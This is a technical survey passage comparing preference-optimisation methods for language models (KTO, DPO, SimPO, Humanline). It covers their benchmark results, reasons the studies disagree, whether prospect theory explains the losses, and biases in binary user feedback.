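The first experiments used four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion). The training data combined human preferences from Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. DPO training used the ranked pairs, and KTO training used the same answers, each labelled good or bad. GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The reference answers were of the kind used for supervised fine-tuning, and people had often written them.

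After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Up to 7 billion parameters, however, preference training added almost nothing to fine-tuning alone, so the comparison at those sizes is not very informative. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, with statistically significant gaps at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

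Part of DPO's trouble without fine-tuning was that its answers became much longer. They tended to ramble and include whole invented conversations, while KTO kept the average length roughly constant. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by KTO. These results favour KTO for developers who want to skip fine-tuning, but most developers don't skip it.

Skipping fine-tuning had mixed effects on newer models. With Llama-3 8B, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.6% to 11.3% but lowered the GSM8K score from 60.2 to 57.9. With Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, it raised the win rate from 13.0% to 16.6% but lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 32.4 to 20.4.

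Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a simplified PPO on the existing answers, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, it performed as well as DPO on all the models except Llama-30B, though it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

KTO also outperformed DPO by a large margin on a different model, Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat. The researchers trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback. In another run, they kept only one answer per prompt, which eliminated the pairs and halved the data.

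| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

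The first five benchmarks have known correct answers or automatic tests. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. KTO's advantage over DPO is mainly in mathematics, reasoning and chat, and it did worse than DPO on TydiQA. The version of KTO trained on one answer per prompt, which used half the data, beat DPO on five of the six benchmarks, though by less than a point on HumanEval, and scored 0.2 points lower on MMLU.

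### Human judges and GPT-4

Ethayarajh and colleagues also had workers at an annotation company judge two Mistral 7B models, one trained with DPO and one with KTO. The workers saw a conversation from OpenAssistant's test set with two replies, one from a model and one from the dataset, and chose the more appropriate reply. They skipped questions that needed special expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model.

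| Judge | KTO's wins over the reference answers | DPO's wins over the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. KTO's lead is statistically significant with the human judges but not with GPT-4. Nobody compared the two models' answers directly.

The human margin is 5.6 points wider than GPT-4's, which is about one standard error if the two sets of judgments are independent. The KTO paper attributes the difference to the fact that maximising the likelihood of preferences need not maximise the value people get from answers, but the numbers are too noisy to support much of an explanation. GPT-4 agreed with individual human choices 68.7% of the time for KTO's answers and 65.9% for DPO's.

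### Training without the pairs

The answers in these experiments still came from ranked pairs, so KTO might have benefited from training on both a good and a bad answer to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on OpenAssistant, again with Mistral 7B, by keeping only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safest conclusion is that KTO, with far less data, did no worse than DPO.

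In another test, they randomly discarded good answers from Llama-7B's training data and kept all the bad ones. Even with 90% discarded, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones, KTO matched or exceeded DPO trained on the full set. To compensate for the imbalance, they gave each good answer a weight of 13.33, so good answers together counted a third more than bad ones.

This is good evidence that KTO can handle unequal numbers of labels. It is weaker evidence about product logs, because random discarding leaves the mix of prompts almost unchanged. In a real log, good and bad labels often come from different kinds of prompts, which is the problem BCO's weights address. Llama-7B was also one of the smaller models on which DPO had added little to fine-tuning, so DPO's score was not hard to match.

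### The case for pairs

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed another loss for ranked pairs and compared it with KTO, DPO and several others. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and asks the preferred answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\bar{\ell}(y_w) - \bar{\ell}(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad \bar{\ell}(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

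Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it stops the loss from rewarding length.

The experiments started from four models. Two were base models that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback's pairs. The other two were Instruct models, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Each Instruct model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, a small ranking model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

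The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and opponent, and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | KTO | SimPO | GSM8K: before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 13.1 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 18.2 | 14.2 | 22.0 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
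| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 33.1 | 44.7 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

In chat, DPO beat KTO from every starting model, and SimPO beat both. Results were nearly the same on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo was again the judge, but this time it compared the models' answers with those of an older GPT-4. KTO beat DPO only with Mistral Instruct, with a win rate of 17.9% to DPO's 16.3%.

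On GSM8K, KTO scored higher than DPO from three of the four starting points, but it raised the score only for the Mistral base model. For the two Llama models, KTO's advantage was mostly that it lowered the score less than DPO did.

### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether pairs matter. It compared losses that depend on the gap between two answers, such as DPO and SimPO, with losses that treat each answer separately, including NCA and APO-Zero. It did not test KTO itself, but APO-Zero is KTO with the reference point fixed at zero. Training with each loss started from a fine-tuned model and included a search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

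After this tuning, every other method performed about the same as DPO or worse. Performance depended more on whether a loss compared two answers than on how it scored an answer. The experiments covered summaries, chat and mathematics, with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific biases. Suppose, as an invented example, that two answers have scaled implied rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, and training on other prompts then raises both by 2. The gap is still 1, so the DPO loss stays at 0.31. The APO-Zero loss for the two answers, written so that it cannot go negative, rises from 0.76 to 0.89. Training with APO-Zero must then correct the shared rise as well as separate the answers, even though the rise doesn't change which answer is better. The researchers found that differences between the losses appeared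 mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

KTO's moving reference point could offset part of a rise shared by the whole batch, but not a rise limited to a single prompt. Because all the training data in this comparison consisted of pairs, the comparison could not show whether a larger supply of separate labels would make up the difference.

Li (2026) did include KTO in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on pairs of answers to GSM8K's training problems, using the same data, optimiser and learning rate for each loss. Each score is the percentage of 1,319 test problems that a model solved, checked automatically.

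| Model size | Before | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 26.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

KTO and DPO are close at the three smaller sizes, and DPO leads by 3.6 points at the largest. The 3-billion-parameter scores mostly reflect formatting, because the untrained model solved 62.9% of the problems when the marking ignored format. At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. A check with the 3-billion-parameter model suggests that LoRA did not cause the change in ranking.

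He also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 losses, including KTO, five times per loss. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The test was so strict that even one loss's 4.1-point lead was not significant, so the result does not show that the losses are equal. Outside GSM8K, the choice of loss hardly mattered. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five training methods, including KTO and DPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another.

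### Why the results disagree

Zephyr and the Mistral base model in the SimPO experiments followed nearly the same recipe, so the two research groups' results can be compared directly. Both models started with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of about 6%, without length adjustment, but the groups got opposite rankings of DPO and KTO. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the win rate to 7.8% and KTO raised it to 12.5%. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised it to 12.5% and KTO to 9.1%. Both groups found that KTO beat DPO on GSM8K, by 13.5 and 16.8 points.

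Tuning probably accounts for much of the reversal in chat. Meng and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ for DPO, while the KTO paper used 0.1 for both methods in its standard runs. Meng and colleagues also searched learning rates for KTO only up to $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the value that its designers now recommend. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same upper limit in their main comparison, and Li used $10^{-6}$ throughout. None of these three studies shows how KTO performs at the recommended learning rate.

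The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the original experiments used an even lower one, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, for both KTO and DPO. They also used the RMSProp optimiser, whereas Meng and colleagues used Adam, and the same learning rate can produce different steps under the two. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because Meng and colleagues thank one of KTO's designers in the SimPO paper's acknowledgements for advice on reproducing KTO.

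KTO also has more settings to tune than DPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three, $\beta$ and a weight for each of the two labels, whereas DPO has only $\beta$. Meng and colleagues left both weights at 1, which is reasonable when there are as many good labels as bad ones but may not be the best choice.

The ranking of methods also depends on the starting model. KTO beat DPO on GSM8K by nearly 17 points with the Mistral base model but trailed it by 1.5 points with Mistral Instruct. SimPO moved from last to first as model size increased in Li's experiments. A ranking from one model is therefore a poor guide to another, and even the 2026 studies used model families from 2024 or earlier.

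Scores on chat benchmarks depend on a judge's taste, whereas GSM8K has correct answers, and a model's score on it can also fall if the model loses abilities it had before. A developer who cares most about chat has good reason to start with a pairwise loss if pairs are available. The evidence for mathematics is mixed. KTO did better after training on general chat data, but DPO did better in the largest model trained on mathematics.

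### When preferences contradict one another

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer noise as another explanation. They recommend DPO when the preference data has little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when it has more of both. They base this advice partly on the theorem mentioned earlier, about a prompt with two answers and raters who disagree.

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A, with $p$ above one half, and the rest prefer B. Let $u = \beta[h(A) - h(B)]$ be the gap in scaled implied reward. DPO's expected loss is

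$$-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

and its minimum is at $\sigma(u) = p$, where the predicted preference matches the observed one. Solving for the policy's probabilities gives the limit on DPO described earlier: its best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$.

DPO's best policy favours the minority's choice only if the reference model favours B by more than this factor. The table shows the factor for several splits.

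| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 59,049 | 9 | 3 |

For a 60:40 split, the threshold is about 58:1 at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 but only 1.5:1 at $\beta = 1$.

Odds of 58 to 1 amount to only 4 nats over a whole answer. If each token lowers the log-probability by one nat, five extra tokens make an answer 148 times less probable. The condition could therefore hold simply because the majority preferred a longer answer. But users are affected by how often the policy gives any answer of that kind, and that probability can be spread over many different wordings.

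For KTO, the paper states that the optimal policy always gives the majority's answer, A, when the two labels have equal weight. The algebra in the proof supports only the claim that each update favours A over B when the reference point is held fixed. Since the reference point also depends on the policy, always answering A may not minimise the loss.

For example, suppose the 60:40 split has $\beta = 0.1$, both weights at 1, and a reference model that favours B by 30 nats. If the policy always answers A, then A's implied reward equals the KL divergence, so A sits at the reference point and the total expected loss for the two answers is 0.90. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a lower loss, 0.87. Training would still push towards A, because the trainer does not compute gradients through the reference point. The theorem therefore holds for the direction of KTO's updates, but not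 for where the loss is lowest.

It is also unclear how much the theorem explains the experimental results. Most training prompts have only one recorded preference, which can be contradicted only by preferences on similar prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that noise in UltraFeedback's AI ratings helped KTO beat DPO on that dataset, but Meng and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for their base models and found that DPO beat KTO in chat. A better test would add known amounts of contradictory labels and compare KTO and DPO at each level, with both properly tuned.

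### Diffusion models

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. Calculating the probability of a finished image takes too much computation, so neither DPO nor KTO can use the implied reward directly. A trainer can instead add noise to a labelled image and compare how well the policy and the reference model predict that noise. If the policy predicts it better, the image has in effect become more probable under the policy.

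Diffusion-KTO, which Shufan Li and co-workers introduced in 2024, uses this substitute to train on likes and dislikes of single images. They reported that it did better than Diffusion-DPO, the corresponding method for pairs, in both human judgments and automatic scores. The result agrees with the early text experiments, but it also comes from the group that designed the method.

The exact probability of an answer is also impractical to compute for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* replaces the log-probability with a lower bound, estimated by hiding random tokens and training the model to restore them. The random choice of tokens adds noise to each implied reward. KTO passes that reward through a curved function, so the noise causes bias,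 because the average of the function's outputs differs from its output for the average reward. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model it started from. This suggests that binary labels can improve a diffusion language model, but the comparison did not test whether ranked pairs would improve it more.

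## Whether human psychology explains why these losses work

Ethayarajh and colleagues derived KTO from the value function in Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory. The theory also partly describes the shape of these losses, because DPO and KTO both measure answers from a reference point and give less and less credit for further gains. It is controversial whether prospect theory explains why the losses produce good models. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the parallels with the theory suggest these losses "work in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making".

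### The case for psychology

Preference training is supposed to produce answers that people value, so its loss depends on an assumption about how that value changes as answers improve. With a linear value function, each further gain counts as much as the last. Under prospect theory, changes matter most near the reference point, and decades of experiments with money support this. If people judge text the same way, a loss shaped like prospect theory's value function concentrates training on the answers where a change matters most to them.

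These losses can work without an exact model of human judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with hardware-aware methods, whose designers take the limits of the hardware into account. In a footnote, they say they do not mean "that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behavior".

If the psychological account is right, human-aware losses should do better than others, KTO should get worse without its psychological features, and restoring a part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out should help. Experiments have supported each prediction to some extent, but most of the results have other possible explanations.

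### Comparing human-aware losses with others

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and their offline version of PPO with two losses outside the family, conditional fine-tuning and SLiC. They used the same seven Pythia and Llama models, training data and GPT-4 judge as in their first comparison of KTO with DPO.

The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other two at every model size, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with human-aware losses were the only ones to win at least half of their comparisons with the reference answers.

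This is weak evidence that human psychology explains why the losses work, because the losses also differ in other ways. DPO and offline PPO measure every answer against a reference model, while conditional fine-tuning and SLiC do not. Conditional fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce bad answers after a marker that labels them bad, whereas DPO and PPO make those answers less probable. The researchers also had to adapt some of the methods. They gave offline PPO a KL penalty and unusually wide clipping limits of 0.25 and 4, and they replaced SLiC's second term with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. They acknowledge that the losses within each group are too diverse for the comparison to show that human-aware losses are better as a class.

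Belonging to the family of human-aware losses cannot by itself explain why a loss works. As shown earlier, adding a term that stays fixed during training makes the conditional fine-tuning loss human-aware without changing the trained model. The family is also very broad. The latest version of the KTO paper no longer requires the value function to be concave for gains, so the family includes functions that rise ever more steeply, unlike human value. Any benefit must therefore come from particular features of a loss.

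### Changing the parts of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested those features by changing one part of KTO at a time and training Zephyr on UltraFeedback with each version. The last column averages six benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, on which the versions differed by at most about two points.

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
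| Standard | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| Logarithm of the logistic function (concave everywhere) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| Identity function (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
| No reference model, good answers weighted 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |

Standard KTO has the best average, which fits the psychological account. The researchers give no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

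Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by about four points on each of the two reasoning benchmarks. But zero is still a reference point, at which an answer is exactly as probable as before training. This is arguably the closest equivalent to what a gambler already has. The experiment is therefore evidence for using KTO's moving reference point rather than a fixed one, but it does not show what happens without any reference point.

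The score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed with the straight line, which removes diminishing sensitivity. The reason might be psychological, in that the loss no longer matches how people feel about gains and losses, but it could also be purely technical. With a straight line, the loss for a bad answer keeps falling without limit as the answer becomes less probable, so training keeps lowering its probability. The logistic function prevents this by levelling off.

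The concave version, which is the most informative, uses the same function as DPO, $\log\sigma$, and its average of 36.4 is close to DPO's 36.1. Much of KTO's advantage over DPO in this experiment may therefore come from the part of the curve below the reference point, where the logistic function is convex. In prospect theory, convexity there means people take risks to avoid losses. In training, it makes KTO ignore examples that strongly contradict the rest of the data, which would help with wrong labels even if people didn't take such risks.

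Loss aversion is the best-known feature of prospect theory, and another set of runs comes close to testing it. The researchers kept the weight on bad answers at 1 and varied the weight on good ones. UltraFeedback's split pairs contain equal numbers of each, so a weight of 0.5 on good answers makes bad ones count twice as much. That ratio is close to the average loss aversion in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis.

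| Weight on good answers | Bad answers relative to good | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Weighting bad answers more heavily than good ones, roughly in line with human loss aversion, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points. Strongly favouring good answers also lowered both reasoning scores, and equal weights gave the best results on both. The general recommendation for KTO is to weight good answers equally or slightly more, which also runs against human loss aversion.

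KTO assigns these weights by label, so a defender of the psychological account could fairly say that the runs did not test Tversky and Kahneman's original form of loss aversion. For the same reason, KTO's success is not evidence for that form. This point is sometimes missing from surveys of preference tuning. For example, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes KTO as taking human loss aversion into account, although KTO's default settings have none.

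### Preferences and felt value

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to model value directly, which is that preferences do not determine it. They define the felt value of an answer as $\sigma(\beta[r(x,y) - z_0])$, where $r$ is the true reward and $z_0$ is the reader's reference point. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, and compare two readers with invented rewards for the same two answers:

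| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of preferring A | Felt value of A | Felt value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied reader | 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Dissatisfied reader | −1 | −2 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The second reader's rewards are 3 lower for both answers, which leaves the predicted preferences and the optimal policy unchanged. But the first reader is happy with either answer and the second with neither. A method that only fits preferences cannot tell the two readers apart. The theorem generalises this example to any reward function, because adding a constant to all the rewards changes every felt value but not the preferences.

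The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. This makes sense for a reader whose standards come from elsewhere, such as from other chatbots. It fits less well with the definition of a human-aware loss, in which the reference point is an average reward over answers to the same prompt. If all those rewards fell by 3, the reference point would fall by 3 too, and the felt values would not change.

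Ethayarajh and colleagues use the theorem to explain KTO's larger lead with human judges, but the labels in that comparison came from splitting preference pairs, so they don't show whether a reader liked both answers or neither. KTO's training data therefore held no more information than DPO's about how much people valued each answer. The theorem is a better argument for collecting labels on single answers than for KTO's particular loss.

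### Adding probability weights

KTO leaves out the decision weights from prospect theory. Humanline, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, restores them to explain why online training usually produces better models than offline training. DPO and KTO usually train offline, on a fixed collection of answers. In online training, which is slower, the policy generates new answers as it learns, and a reward model or automatic checker scores them.

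Liu and colleagues argue that people judge a model by the answers they think it is likely to give, and that they overestimate the chance of extreme ones. Ideally, then, training would sample answers with their perceived probabilities $\omega$. If it samples from some other distribution $Q$ instead, the error in a person's expected utility $u$ has a limit:

$$|u_\omega - u_Q| \le \|v\|_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

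Here $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that the value function can take. If that is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.02, the error is at most 0.2. (The limit requires a bounded value function, which rules out Tversky and Kahneman's original.)

On this account, online training helps because what people expect of the current policy is closer to its own answers than to another model's. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with curves but do not measure anyone's expectations. They assume that people distort the probabilities of text the same way they distort the probabilities of gambles, and say that measuring the distortion would be intractable because there are so many possible answers.

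#### From decision weights to clipping

Second, they argue that PPO's clipping already reproduces a human bias. The argument also covers Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO that computes an answer's advantage by comparing its score with those of other answers to the same prompt.

The derivation starts from Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula. For an answer with a tiny probability $p$, the formula reduces to about $p^\gamma$ if the total probability of more extreme answers is negligible. Since $p$ is a product of token probabilities, the trainer can apply the weight one token at a time. It divides each token's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and ignores the token if this ratio is below a random threshold. The threshold is a constant multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, whose distribution depends on $\gamma$.

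Liu and colleagues then add a similar rule for ratios that are too high, and allow more kinds of distributions for the random numbers. If the spread of these distributions shrinks to zero, the thresholds become fixed limits. Tokens outside the limits have no effect on training, as in the clipped part of PPO and GRPO.

That last step, however, goes beyond prospect theory. With the median $\gamma$ of 0.61, the random number averages 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold varies widely. No $\gamma$ in the human range gives a fixed threshold above zero. The spread can vanish only because the wider range of distributions has a second parameter, which has no counterpart in prospect theory. The resulting limits can also be almost anywhere, whatever $\gamma$ is. The proof shows that clipping and human-like sampling are both special cases of a more general method, but it does not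 show that clipping reproduces the human bias.

#### The two changes and their results

A developer can add Humanline to any loss that uses a reference model, such as DPO, KTO or GRPO, by making two changes:

- Syncing regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The trainer makes the copy after computing the loss but before updating the policy, so the reference model stays slightly behind.
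- Clipping limits each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss. The usual limits are 0.22 and 4.48, or −1.5 and +1.5 in nats.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, with unadjusted ones in brackets.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
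|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

Humanline closed the gap with online training for all three losses on the length-adjusted measure. The unadjusted results are weaker, especially for KTO, whose win rate barely changed. Humanline made KTO's answers about 15% shorter, which helps explain why the two measures differ. The online GRPO run was also limited because it trained on only two scored answers per prompt, whereas GRPO can learn from larger groups with finer scores.

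The result depends on good data. With Gemma-2 27B and DPO, Humanline scored 67.5% when the answers came from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, about the same as online training at 66.5%. With answers from Llama-3 8B, it scored only 56.3%, still well above the 48.6% for ordinary offline training.

For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. Generating new answers 64 times less often than in the online run made the model significantly worse. With Humanline, a model trained on the same schedule matched the online model, and both solved about 59% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test set.

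These results are useful for anyone who wants to avoid the time online training takes. In the instruction-following experiments, offline GRPO with Humanline took less than a sixth of the time of online GRPO. In *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, an article from his own business school, Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh says that the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 combined online training with Humanline.

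#### Does the psychology explain Humanline?

Syncing accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the model did no better than with ordinary offline training, although clipping was also needed to match online training fully. This is a problem for the psychological account, because only clipping comes from the formula for decision weights. Syncing rests on the looser argument that people judge a model by a higher standard as it improves.

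A technical explanation fits at least as well. The online runs of DPO and KTO also updated the reference model regularly, while the offline runs never did, so part of the advantage of online training may come from an up-to-date reference model. Frequent updates also keep the policy close to the reference model, so implied rewards tend to stay small. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so the curvature meant to reflect human psychology has less effect there.

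The best syncing frequency also varied. Syncing every one to four steps worked well for instruction-following, but the mathematics run collapsed when synced at every step and needed 12 to 24 steps between syncs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's instability. If syncing worked by tracking readers' standards, the best frequency should depend on the readers.

The exact clipping limits did not matter much either. Five pairs of limits gave DPO win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. None of the pairs came from measurements of people. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers regard prospect theory as only one possible explanation, though their experiments support it.

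### Reaching the same losses without psychology

Statistics alone can also produce KTO's basic loss, as its link to total variation showed. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, wanted to explain why safety training makes a model represent harmful and safe prompts differently. They wrote KTO's basic loss as the sum of two averages, where $u$ is an answer's scaled distance from the reference point:

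$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[1-\sigma(u)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\sigma(u)\big]$$

If we treat $\sigma(u)$ as the probability that a classifier calls an answer good, the first average is the share of good answers it calls bad, and the second is the share of bad answers it calls good. KTO's basic loss is the sum of these two error rates.

Suppose again that clear explanations make up 60% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. Before training, the classifier guesses at random, so its error rates on good and bad answers add up to 1. If it learns to call all clear explanations good and everything else bad, it misclassifies 40% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, which add up to 0.5. Haldar and colleagues prove that the lowest possible total is 1 minus the total variation distance between good and bad answers. That distance is 0.5 here, so no classifier can do better.

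This account explains two features of KTO that do not come from prospect theory. The loss levels off in both directions because an error rate cannot go below 0 or above 1, and it has no loss aversion because both kinds of error count equally. Its S-shaped curve is a smooth version of the step between a wrong answer and a right one.

The classification account also has gaps. Haldar and colleagues treat the reference point as a constant, so their theorem does not explain why a moving one worked better. BCO's bound on the DPO loss leads to a moving reference point, but a different one from KTO's. Haldar and colleagues' theorem also does not predict which loss will train the best model. It led them to design another loss, KLDO, much as prospect theory led to KTO, but a theory can inspire a useful loss without explaining why that loss works.

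### Machine-made labels and mathematics

How people feel about an answer seems to matter least in some of the settings where these methods do best. With Zephyr, KTO's largest advantage over DPO was on GSM8K, a math benchmark where answers are right or wrong whatever anyone feels about them. The training labels came from UltraFeedback's AI rater. A human bias could still have entered through those labels if language models share it, but that would need separate evidence.

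Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that KTO copes well with noisy AI ratings. This is plausible, but the explanation is statistical. A loss that gives little weight to contradictory examples should help with noisy labels from any source, whether or not the loss resembles human judgement.

Liu and colleagues accept that human utility seems irrelevant to whether a mathematical solution is correct, but suggest that a perceptual bias may help because the model still reasons in language, which people created. They don't explain how a reader's misjudgement of probabilities would lead to more correct solutions. Limiting how far each update can go is a simpler explanation for the improvement when a model trains on answers from an older version of itself.

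The experiments therefore give good reason to use a value function that levels off, and some reason to use a moving reference point. They do not show that these features help because human judgment shares them. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text, and they leave measuring a better one to future work. Researchers could then fit a loss to real readers and compare it with a differently shaped loss that handles noisy labels equally well. If the psychological account is right, a model trained with the fitted loss should produce answers that those readers value more.

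## Good-or-bad labels from real users

Most of the binary labels in the experiments so far came from split pairs or an AI rater's scores. In a product, labels come from users, who press a rating button, click on something, or write a next message that hints at what they thought. Most users don't rate most answers, so to produce labels that match a product's log, a simulated user has to reproduce whether people rate an answer as well as what they think of it.

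### Who rates and who stays silent

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to mark it with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The hearts are concentrated in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as they end a conversation.

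There is little public evidence on who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, aiming for people who had given feedback. Over three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. Of those who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the buttons. Among 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, about a third did not know the features existed. The sample does not represent ChatGPT's users, but it suggests that ratings come disproportionately from frequent users.

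Silence can distort approval rates even when every rating is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 readers are satisfied with an answer. If 1% of the satisfied readers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the log contains 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. The approval rate is 47%, so KTO with equal weights would make the answer less probable, although 90% of readers liked it. In general,

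$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}$$

where $q$ is the approval rate among raters, $s$ is the share of all readers who are satisfied, and $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied readers leave a rating. If the last term is the same for every answer, it acts like a strict or lenient rater, and balancing KTO's weights largely corrects for it. Balancing does not help if the term varies between kinds of answer. BCO's matching can correct for differences between prompts, but not for a type of answer, such as a warm farewell, that attracts ratings whatever its quality.

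### Training on Love reactions

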